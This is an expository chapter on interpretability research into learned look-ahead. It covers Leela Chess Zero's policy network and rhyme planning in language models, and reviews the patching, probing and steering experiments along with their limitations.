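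## Chess networks: look-ahead that is causally active but does not always decide the move

The Sokoban agent can extend a route over many ticks because it keeps a memory between moves. The chess network that Jenner and colleagues studied has no such memory and processes each position in a single pass through its layers, so any look-ahead has to happen within that pass.

The network belongs to Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine. The full engine searches explicitly through a tree of moves, but Jenner and colleagues used only the policy network, which assigns a probability to each legal move in a position. A bot that plays with such a network alone has reached ratings above 2600 on Lichess.

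The policy network is a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so every activation belongs to a square. An attention head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, which set how much information each square takes from every other. A move's final score depends only on the activations at the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands (the target square). Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network also stores future moves on the squares involved.

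In one of their puzzles, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn has to capture it, and a white rook gives checkmate on h4. Counting each player's turn as one move, the first move's target is g6 and the third's is h4. If the network looks ahead, information at h4 should affect its decision to play the knight to g6.

### What patching found

Jenner and colleagues used the puzzles and altered boards described earlier, which they had chosen using a weaker network. Each altered board has one pawn added or removed, or one piece moved, which cuts the strong network's probability for the best move to below 10%.

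They then ran the network on the original board but replaced the activation of one square at one layer with the corresponding activation from the altered board. They measured how far this lowered the log odds of the best move, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is that move's probability.

In early layers, the altered square mattered most because the two boards differ only there. In late layers, the first move's target square mattered most because the network reads its answer from that square. In the middle layers, the third move's target square became important. Patching it at layer 10 lowered the log odds by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential of the other 61 squares in each puzzle lowered the log odds by an average of 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to 37%.

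One attention head in layer 12 seems to carry this information from the third move's target square to the first move's target square. In 29.8% of puzzles, the weight controlling this transfer was the head's largest. Setting that single weight to zero lowered the log odds of the best move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had much less effect.

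A third experiment examined the consequences of the third move. Some heads link squares the way a particular piece moves, so a "rook head" links squares along rows and columns. In the example, the edit would block information leaving h4 through the rook heads, except to the square the rook comes from. The network could then still represent the rook's move to h4 but would lose much of its information about what the rook does there. This kind of edit lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles tested. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

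A probe given the first move's target square predicted the third move's target square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a network with random weights.

### What the choice of puzzles allows one to conclude

Jenner and colleagues selected only altered boards that change the network's preferred move, so some activations were bound to have large effects. The location of those effects is informative because the researchers did not use the third move's target square to select the boards.

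A network that had learned the stored pattern "this sacrifice works when a rook can reach h4" might well also keep the relevant information at h4. The patching result could then be about as likely under a stored pattern as under look-ahead, which means a likelihood ratio close to 1. The rook-head experiment is the hardest to explain with a stored pattern, because the edit works through the heads for a piece that has not yet reached the square.

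The puzzles are also unusual in that the opponent's reply lands on the first move's target square in 83% of them, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% before the selection. The effects were generally weaker in the remaining puzzles, where zeroing the single weight in layer 12 had less effect than zeroing the other 4,095. Jenner and colleagues do not claim that the network looks ahead in every position.

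"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" acknowledges that it lacks a precise account of how the network looks ahead. It also follows only one line of play per puzzle, so it finds evidence of look-ahead but does not test for search, in which the network would compare several lines.

### Longer lines and rival lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these experiments and sorted the puzzles by which moves share a target square. The head in layer 12 mattered most when the opponent captured on the first move's target square and the third move landed elsewhere, as in the knight sacrifice. When all three moves landed on different squares, no single head had a strong effect.

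The fifth move's target had a noticeable effect in most groups of longer puzzles, but the seventh move's target had only a small one. A probe for the seventh move did only slightly better than one on a random network. The layer-12 head also carried information from the fifth move's target to the first move's target when the same pattern of captures occurred later in the line. This suggests that the network reuses one mechanism at several depths instead of having separate rules for each. However, the mechanism depends heavily on the pattern of captures, and Cruz says the experiments cannot establish whether the network plans or matches sophisticated patterns.

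Cruz also tested whether the network considers rival lines, using puzzles in which two first moves each had a probability of at least 30% and led to clear but separate continuations. Only about 600 of four million puzzles met all the conditions. Patching the third move's target in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other line. Cruz takes this as evidence that the network considers several sequences of moves.

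The result is weaker evidence of comparison than it seems, because the probabilities must add up to 1. Suppose moves A and B both have a score of 2 and all other moves have negligible probability, so A and B each have a probability of 50%. If a patch lowers B's score to 1, A's probability rises to 73%, although A's own score has not changed. This would happen even if the network scored each move separately with a heuristic.

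Cruz found that the layer-12 head handled the two lines independently when both had the pattern it responds to, which fits the network scoring each line separately. The network could still be doing a simple kind of search if each score reflects the predicted consequences of its line and the output picks the higher one. The effect of the third move's target is some evidence that the scores reflect consequences, but it does not show that the network compares the lines beyond picking the higher score.

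### Solutions that disappear before the output

Both studies relied mainly on puzzles that the network solves. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025, revised 2026) examined puzzles that the network gets wrong after seeming to find the answer.

Sandmann and colleagues used the logit lens, which reads a network's provisional answer at an intermediate layer. It sets the contributions of all later layers to zero and passes the result through the normal output stage. The readings appear to be meaningful despite this drastic ablation. In games between them, playing strength rose from an Elo rating of 609 after the first layer to 1670 after the second-to-last and 2268 for the full network.

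In 8,648 difficult puzzles, the correct move ranked first at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. In one of these "forgotten" puzzles, the winning rook sacrifice had a probability of 88% at layer 10 and 61% just before the last layer, but only 12% in the output. The network gave a higher final probability to a rook move that gave up no material. This pattern is common, since 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice and the network chose a quiet move instead in 68.3%.

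Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments on the forgotten puzzles, because a correct move that briefly ranks first could be a lucky guess or the product of a simple rule. Patching the third move's target again had an unusually large effect, though smaller than in solved puzzles. A probe identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. Zeroing the single weight in layer 12 again lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of cases.

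They also tested whether the provisional answer depended on look-ahead, using 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching had shown signs of look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first just before the last layer. The table shows how often different cuts changed the answer at that point.

| Attention weights set to zero | Correct move loses first place | Its log odds fall by more than 1 |
|---|---|---|
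| Third target to first target, layer-12 head | 29.9% | 14.7% |
| All 4,095 other weights in that head | 9.8% | 1.6% |
| Third target to first target, in that head and one in layer 13 | 44.4% | 26.6% |
| Strongest other weight in each of those two heads | 7.5% | 1.7% |

The cuts have a specific effect, much larger than that of the controls. The head in layer 13 partly makes up for the loss of the first head, a small case of self-repair. But even after both cuts, the correct move still ranked first in more than half of the puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues call their figures lower bounds because information can take other routes. That is reasonable, but heuristics may also have been enough to produce some of these provisional answers.

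The network's estimate of who will win is another reason to doubt that it fully solves these puzzles internally. In the forgotten positions, it gave the player to move an average 21.6% chance of winning, compared with 63.0% in solved ones. After the correct move, the estimate for the forgotten puzzles rose to 75.6%. The estimate reflects the network's own expected play, so Sandmann and colleagues attribute the low first estimate to the bad moves the network is likely to play. Even so, the final layer does not represent most of these positions as wins.

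### When look-ahead has an effect but does not decide

An edit can have the same effect in two positions but change the move in only one. As a simplified example, suppose there are two legal moves, a sacrifice and a quiet move. Look-ahead adds 3 to the log odds of the sacrifice, a preference for safe play subtracts 1 in position X and 4 in position Y, and nothing else affects them. An edit that removes look-ahead's contribution lowers the log odds by 3 in both positions. In X they fall from 2 to −1, so the preferred move changes from the sacrifice to the quiet move. In Y they fall from −1 to −4, so the quiet move is preferred both before and after the edit.

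| Position | Look-ahead | Safe play | Log odds | Probability of sacrifice | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | −1 | 2 | 88% | Sacrifice |
| X, look-ahead removed | 0 | −1 | −1 | 27% | Quiet |
| Y | 3 | −4 | −1 | 27% | Quiet |
| Y, look-ahead removed | 0 | −4 | −4 | 2% | Quiet |

Removing look-ahead lowers the log odds by 3 in both positions. This changes the move in X, but in Y the network plays the quiet move with or without look-ahead, so look-ahead is active there but does not decide the move. The change in log odds alone would not reveal this difference.

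Jenner and colleagues' figure of 1.88 has the same limitation. In the puzzles that the network solved in Sandmann and colleagues' study, the median probability of the correct move was 79.5%. Reducing its log odds by 1.88 would lower that to 37%, and the correct move could still rank first if the remaining probability were spread over many moves. To show that look-ahead decides the move, researchers also have to report how often removing it changes the network's first choice.

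Bush and colleagues' definition of planning requires a system's plans to guide its actions. Even if the network had formed and evaluated a complete plan in position Y, it would not have acted on that plan. However, a wrong move does not prove that the network failed to look ahead.

When the final layer prefers the quiet move, the network fails by the standard of its own training, at least on these positions. The policy network learns to reproduce the results of the engine's search. Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, and it gave the correct move 93.1% of the weight on average.

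The last layer still greatly increases the network's playing strength, which is a fairer measure of its value than a comparison on forgotten and solved puzzles. The layer before it ranks the correct move first in 43.7% of forgotten puzzles and 76.7% of solved ones, while the full network scores 0% and 100% by definition. Because the full network's answers determined which puzzles went into each set, moves read from any other layer would look better on the forgotten puzzles and worse on the solved ones.

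### Steering against safe play

To find out what displaces the correct moves, Sandmann and colleagues measured what kinds of moves each layer prefers. They used the evaluation terms of an older chess program, Stockfish 8, which score properties such as king safety and threats. If $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability that layer $\ell$ gives move $m$, and $\Delta c_m$ is the change that the move makes to property $c$, the layer's preference is

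$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\Delta c_m.$$

Late layers increasingly favoured moves that protect the player's king and reduce the opponent's threats. For each preference, the researchers computed the direction in activation space that most increases it in the final output, averaged over 10,000 positions from ordinary games. The most effective edit steered against the preference for reducing the opponent's threats, just before the last layer. With it, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

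They ran several controls:

- They chose the layer and strength on a separate set of 10,000 puzzles and removed the 53 puzzles that the two sets shared, so the 71.7% does not come from tuning on the same puzzles.
- On the separate set, the edit gained 519 puzzles and lost 129, which raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.5%.
- They tested 50 random vectors with the same procedure, and these did substantially worse.
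- They steered with the program's other evaluation terms too. When they selected the best term on half of the puzzles, in 200 random splits, a term related to safety always won.

The other terms are a more informative comparison than random vectors of equal length, which are a weak control. The edit also adds a vector half as long as a typical activation to all 64 squares, which is large enough to risk creating unnatural states.

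Another problem is that the direction was computed to make the final output less cautious. The first move of the solution is a capture, check or sacrifice in 98.3% of forgotten puzzles, so an edit that favours such moves would solve many of them. Sandmann and colleagues measured how well each term separates these moves from others. Terms that separated them better also tended to steer better, with a correlation of 0.45. But three of the four safety terms, including the one behind the 71.7%, worked clearly better than this relationship predicts. Favouring these types of move therefore explains part of the effect, but probably not all of it.

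The strongest reason for caution is that, in the separate set, the same edit also solved 34.4% of the puzzles for which no layer had ranked the correct moves first. It solved 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles in that set. With 519 puzzles gained in total, these rates imply that about 280 were forgotten puzzles and about 240 had never been solved at any layer. The higher rate for forgotten puzzles fits the idea that steering makes the network output a solution it had already computed. But nearly half of the gains came from puzzles without such a solution, unless a layer had ranked it below first place.

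Steering at an early layer gives better evidence that the last layer overrides the solution. When Sandmann and colleagues steered at layer 2 instead, about three quarters of the gain in the correct move's log odds still appeared only in the last layer. The edit therefore worked mainly by weakening the last layer's effect, rather than by helping earlier layers find a better solution.

None of this shows that look-ahead produced the recovered moves. In position Y, halving the preference for safe play from −4 to −2 raises the log odds of the sacrifice from −1 to 1, and the network plays it. The result would be the same if the remaining contribution of 3 came from a rule that favours checks instead of from look-ahead. Researchers could separate the two explanations by steering the network while cutting the attention weights that carry look-ahead. If the network then returned to the quiet move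 more often than after control cuts, the recovered solution would depend on look-ahead.

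## Rhyming in language models: is the rhyme word planned or looked up late?

Unlike the chess network, a language model runs a new pass for every token it writes and can use its activations at all earlier tokens. It can therefore leave the choice of a rhyme word until the end of the line and use the earlier text to select it then.

Rhyming couplets are a convenient test of whether a language model plans ahead. A model that has to rhyme with the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" might choose a word such as "rabbit" at the line break and write towards it. Or it might write most of the second line without having chosen a rhyme word, then look back at the end of the first line when the rhyme is due.

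### Which edits separate the two explanations

Whether a model plans the rhyme word or looks it up late, it starts from the sound of the first line's last word. If a researcher replaces the activation at "fright" with one from a line ending in "fear", a model that plans will choose a different word at the line break, and a model that looks back will find a different sound later. The rhyme changes in both cases, so the edit shows only that the model takes the rhyme from that word, which any rhyming model must do.

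Edits at the line break are more informative, and so are edits to the first line's last word at later layers. Suppose a model copies the rhyme from that word to the line break at layer 30, and the tokens of the second line read it only from there. Editing the word at layer 40 would then have no effect on the rhyme. If those tokens instead read the word directly at layer 50, the same edit would still change the rhyme.

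| Edit | Rhyme copied to the line break | Rhyme looked up at the last word |
|---|---|---|
| Last word, layer 10 | Rhyme changes | Rhyme changes |
| Last word, layer 40 | No change | Rhyme changes |
| Line break, layer 40 | Rhyme changes | No change |

Even a successful edit at the line break shows only where the model stores the information. The line break might hold just the sound "-ight", which the model uses only when it predicts the last word. A plan should also shape the words before its target, so researchers distinguish forward planning, in which an early representation causes the later word, from backward planning, in which that representation also shapes the words in between.

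### Candidate rhyme words in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported the first causal evidence, from Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used a transcoder, a second network that approximates the model's MLPs with a large set of features, few of which are active at once. Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break after "grab it".

The model normally continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Suppressing the "rabbit" features made it write "His hunger was a powerful habit". The edit changed the middle of the line as well as its end. In the unedited model, the "rabbit" features activated features that lead to comparisons such as "like a", which fits before "rabbit" better than before "habit".

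The researchers then inserted features for "rabbit" and "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems. The second line ended with the inserted word in 70% of cases. A model that chose its last word only by matching the first line's sound would be unlikely to write "green" after a line ending in "fall" or "light", so the line-break edit can control which word the model writes, not just its sound.

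The sample lines vary in how well they lead up to "green". After "The clouds are gray, the raindrops fall", the model wrote "And all the world is wet and green", which leads to the word naturally. After "There once was a bot named Claude", it wrote "who tried to be helpful and green", where almost any adjective would have fitted. Both count as successes if one looks only at the last word.

Features like these may also need to be far stronger than normal to control the output. In an antonym experiment from the same study, the researchers had to insert features at six times their usual activation, a strength they called unnatural, and the answer began to switch at about four times. These figures don't apply to the rhyme edits.

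In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) object that the Anthropic study's evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one proprietary model, so outsiders can't reproduce it. They also note that the study did not analyse activations at the last word of the first line. It therefore doesn't show how much of the information about the rhyme reaches the second line directly from that word.

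### Steering 23 open models

Maar and colleagues replaced the transcoder with a much simpler method and applied it to 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They defined ten rhyme families, such as words that rhyme with "light", and averaged each model's activations over 85 first lines from each family. To steer from one family to another, they added 1.5 times the difference between the two averages to the activations at a single token, either the last word or the line break. They chose the layer and position that worked best for each model and pair of families.

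Steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the models rhymed correctly without steering, except in a few models that already rhymed poorly. Edits at the last word affected every model, as both explanations predict, but edits at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma-2 9B and Gemma-3 27B.

To measure backward planning, the researchers test whether the second line of a couplet leads to its rhyme without help from the first. One couplet begins "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick", and the model continues "And stood for years, enduring every trick". When steered towards "-ain", it instead ends the line with "enduring sun and rain". The researchers then delete the first line and the final word, and ask the model to complete what is left. Given only "And stood for years, enduring sun and", the model will probably write "rain", because those words already suggest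 it.

In all 23 models, unsteered lines led back to their own rhyme family more often than chance. For most models, steered lines led to the new family at a similar rate. This is evidence against the idea that the models ignore the rhyme until the last word. But the two versions of the example are identical up to "enduring", so the model could have looked back at that point and planned only three words ahead.

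Meaning could also explain part of the effect. Many words that rhyme with "light" are about light or darkness, so a vector averaged over them may encode that theme as well as the sound. A line about sunshine tends to end in "light" whether or not the model planned the word. Averaging over many rhyme words reduces this problem but may not remove it.

In Gemma-2 9B, two attention heads appear to carry much of the steering effect to the second line. For the "brick" couplet, the model's score for the steered continuation minus its score for the original one was −2.6 without steering and 5.48 with it. Giving only these two heads the outputs they have under steering raised the difference to 4.61, which recovers

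$$\frac{4.61 - (-2.6)}{5.48 - (-2.6)} = 89\%$$

of the effect. In the other three couplets tested, the heads recovered 59% to 93%.

Throughout the second line, these heads attend to both the last word and the line break of the first, but they affect the next word only at certain points, usually near the end. That pattern fits a model that looks up the rhyme too late to plan the whole line but early enough to prepare a short phrase rather than just the last word.

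### A rhyme that most models store but don't use

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared the information probes can read at the line break with the effect of patching there. They studied Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion parameters.

In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break predicted the coming rhyme word much better than probes at the first tokens of the second line. The rhyme word came eight tokens after the line break on average, a distance at which probes on ordinary text did no better than guessing from word frequency. The line break's accuracy advantage over the next token also grew with model size, from 0.11 in the smallest Gemma-3 model to 0.38 in the largest.

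Later tokens may not use this information, since the line break could pick up the sound from the rhyme word just before it. Ma and Rui tested this by patching activations between first lines that differ only in their last word, such as "fright" and "fear", and counting how often the second line switched to the other rhyme. The table shows the percentage that switched when they patched every layer at one position.

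| Model | Last word patched | Line break patched |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85 | 67 |
| Qwen3 32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 75 | 2 |

Only Gemma-3 27B uses the rhyme at the line break. When its layers are patched one at a time, edits to the last word work in early layers and lose most of their effect around layer 30. Edits to the line break become effective at about the same depth and peak at 63% in layer 33 (95% interval 48% to 78%). This pattern is expected if the model copies the rhyme from the last word to the line break. In Qwen3 32B and Llama-3.1 70B, edits to the last word do not lose their effect in this way, and edits to the line break have almost no effect at any layer.

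Ma and Rui traced the copying to individual attention heads with path patching, which tests one route through the network at a time. They first ran the original prompt with only the last word's activation replaced, and recorded the outputs of selected heads at the line break. They then ran the original prompt again, replacing only those heads' outputs at the line break with the recorded values. Any effect on the rhyme must therefore have travelled from the last word through those heads to the line break.

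Replacing the whole activation produced the other rhyme in 63% of completions. Editing only five heads, in layers 28 and 30, produced it in 57%, or 90% as often. Editing random sets of heads had no effect, and neither did a similar test on the MLPs at the line break. Editing the fifteen heads that attend most strongly from the line break to the last word had a smaller effect of 32%, so editing more of the network doesn't by itself explain the result.

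All these patching results come from five pairs of prompts, and the effect at layer 33 ranged from 40% to 90% between pairs. Ma and Rui also leave open whether the model normally reads the rhyme from the line break or does so only after a patch. The last word loses its influence around layer 30, which suggests that the model normally reads the rhyme from the line break, since something other than the last word must carry the rhyme from then on.

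### Words that change and words that prepare

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a stricter test. The same representation must cause the model to write both a particular later word (forward planning) and a context that suits that word (backward planning). For example, after "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the next word is "is" whatever the capital is, so the representation doesn't affect the words in between and does not count as a plan.

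In their simplest task, the model has to complete "Someone who handles financial records is". The right continuation is "an accountant", and the model has to anticipate the noun to choose "an" over "a". They tested five Qwen-3 models with transcoders. Only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. The two smallest always wrote "a".

In the larger models, features for words such as "accountant" were active before the models produced "a" or "an". Setting these features to zero made "an" less likely where it was correct. Multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely where the models had wrongly chosen "a". Neither edit had much effect where "a" was correct, perhaps because the models choose "a" by default.

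An "accountant" feature might raise the score for "an" directly, because the two often occur together. To check this, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the edits while holding all other features at their normal values. The effects became much weaker, so most of the influence runs through intermediate features, including ones that promote "a" or "an". Alternatively, the model might treat "an accountant" as one long word. But they found similar planning in sentences such as "there is 1 dog left", where that explanation is less plausible.

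Rhyming couplets gave a different result. Near the end of the second line, features that signal the line is about to end make the model attend back to the end of the first line. Features for the rhyme sound then become active in the second line and eventually promote a rhyming word. This is close to the look-back explanation, though the model attends back slightly before it has to output the word.

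Hanna and Ameisen then replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line. They multiplied the original features by −3 and inserted features from another couplet at seven times their activation. Edits this strong may well take the model off distribution. The larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, while the 14-billion-parameter model rhymed correctly about 60% of the time without an edit. The words in the middle of the second line also changed.

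To test whether the changed words prepared for the new rhyme, the researchers removed the last word from the original and edited second lines, then steered the model towards the new rhyme as it completed each one. It produced the new rhyme equally often for both, so the changed words had not made that rhyme more likely. A researcher who had only counted the changed words would have reported backward planning.

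Without steering, the models completed the original lines with the original rhyme nearly 100% of the time, against about 60% for the edited lines. This second comparison looks more favourable to planning, but the first figure is inflated because the experiment included only couplets that the models had already rhymed correctly.

In a minority of couplets, features for a specific word became active in the 14-billion-parameter model shortly before the word appeared. For example, features for "night" became active before the phrase "in the night". When the researchers used such features to steer the models as they continued simple stories, the models sometimes wrote a whole phrase that suited the word. Larger models did this more often, but few outputs made sense, contained the word and led up to it.

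Pre-training may put little pressure on models to plan further ahead. A model that wrongly predicts "a" still receives the correct "an" before it has to predict "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen suggest that training a model on its own output would create more pressure, because the model would have to continue from its mistakes.

### A test that can return "improvising"

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, designed a test to detect the absence of planning as well as its presence. They count a case as planning only if an earlier feature promotes a specific later token, the target. Suppressing that feature must also remove the target from the output, and change both the next token and at least one token on the way to the target. They call a case improvisation if a feature promotes the target but matters only immediately before it.

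Gemma-2 2B completed the "grab it" couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". No feature met all the conditions. The features that promote "habit" affected the output only at the last step, where they combined with features for sounds and for compulsion, as in "had to grab". Models given the same prompt can therefore differ in whether they plan a rhyme or find it late.

That conclusion comes from one prompt, and the test could have missed other kinds of plan. A model that stored only the sound of the rhyme might have no early feature that promotes "habit" itself. The test also used only features from MLP outputs, whereas Gemma-3 27B moves rhyme information to the line break through attention heads.

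On 60 short programming tasks that the model solves, the test found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11. In one task, the program has to sort pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. A feature for that "1" was already active when the model wrote a comma several tokens earlier. Suppressing the feature made the model close the bracket instead and leave out the sorting rule.

The other 36 tasks received neither label. Some edits met the formal conditions only because they made the model write nonsense, such as a stream of "the". Nainani and colleagues mark these cases "can't say", because an edit that breaks the output also removes the target and changes the words before it.

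### Do the results conflict?

The studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma-2 2B can both be right because they examined different models. Maar and colleagues call implicit planning universal, while Ma and Rui find an active planning site in only one model. This apparent conflict comes mainly from what each group counts as evidence. Maar and colleagues accept an effective edit at the last word, combined with a second line that leads to the rhyme, whereas Ma and Rui test whether information about the rhyme has moved to the line break.

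Both groups tested edits at the line break and found that they work in Gemma-3 27B but have little effect in the Qwen3 and Llama models. The choice between patching and steering doesn't matter much here. When Ma and Rui steered with average differences, as the other group had, they found the same contrast between the three largest models.

Steering at the line break produced the new rhyme in 85% to 95% of completions, compared with 63% for patching. However, the experiments used different prompts, and the steering vector was 1.5 times the average natural difference, whereas a patch inserts a real activation. The higher rate for steering is therefore not better evidence that the model depends on the line break.

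In Gemma-3 27B, the line's last word and the line break can apparently back each other up as sources of the rhyme. Maar and colleagues blocked attention to the last word, to the line break, or to both. The model rhymed and prepared for the rhyme well when they blocked only one, but badly when they blocked both.

The best evidence for planning at the line break in open models comes from the same group's experiments on Gemma-2 9B and Gemma-3 27B. Steering at the line break changed the final rhyme slightly less often than steering at the last word, but scored about as well on the group's planning measures, including how strongly the second line led to the new rhyme. Information held at the line break therefore seems to affect both the rhyme and the words before it in these two models.

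The results for Qwen are harder to reconcile. Maar and colleagues found that second lines lead to their rhymes in every model, while Hanna and Ameisen found little backward planning in couplets. Maar and colleagues' test removes the first line, so even a slight tendency towards the rhyme becomes visible. Hanna and Ameisen's test keeps steering the model towards the new rhyme while it completes the line, and the much stronger effect of the steering could hide a slight tendency. The difference between the steering methods may also matter.

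None of these experiments shows that a model compares possible rhymes by their consequences, which the definition of planning used for the Sokoban agent requires. Claude 3.5 Haiku had features for both "rabbit" and "habit" and switched to "habit" when the researchers suppressed "rabbit", but this would also happen if the model only scored each word and used the highest-scoring one left. A better test would make one candidate easy to rhyme but hard to fit into a sensible line, and check whether the model drops it before writing the words that lead to it.

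### Information for later and information for now

Wilson Wu, John Morris and Lionel Levine (2024) distinguish real anticipation from information that simply helps with the current prediction. They call anticipation pre-caching, because the model computes something now for later use, and they call the other kind of information breadcrumbs.

This distinction differs from the one between planning and improvising. In "an accountant", the planned noun determines the article, so information about the noun is useful immediately. A model could also pre-cache a rhyme sound at the line break and use it only for the last word, without affecting the words in between.

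Researchers can at least check whether the activation helps them predict later text better than the text so far does. This is a hard test to pass for couplets, because anyone who reads "fright" knows which rhyme sound to expect. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* applied the test to stories, where what comes next is harder to predict from the text. Four models with 24 to 32 billion parameters wrote 2,000 stories, and another model marked the main events and recorded whether each one changed a character's inner state, a relationship or the outside world.

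Probes predicted the types of at least the next four events better than a baseline that used only how often each type occurs overall. But the next event was the only one for which they outperformed both of the main text-only predictors. Much of the probes' accuracy on later events may therefore reflect what the story so far makes likely. A stronger text-based predictor might remove their advantage on the next event too.

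Steering gave mixed results. In OLMo, one of the four models, adding a direction for social events raised the share of social events by 17 percentage points at the second-highest strength, and subtracting it lowered the share by 24. Gemma's activations predicted the next social event about as well, but strong steering in either direction reduced the share and often produced degenerate text.

The researchers applied the edit at every token from the end of the prompt to the end of the story. As with the maze and taxi edits, this could have produced the result even if the model had not planned ahead. Editing only at the end of one event, then checking the events after the next one, would be closer to the line-break experiments.
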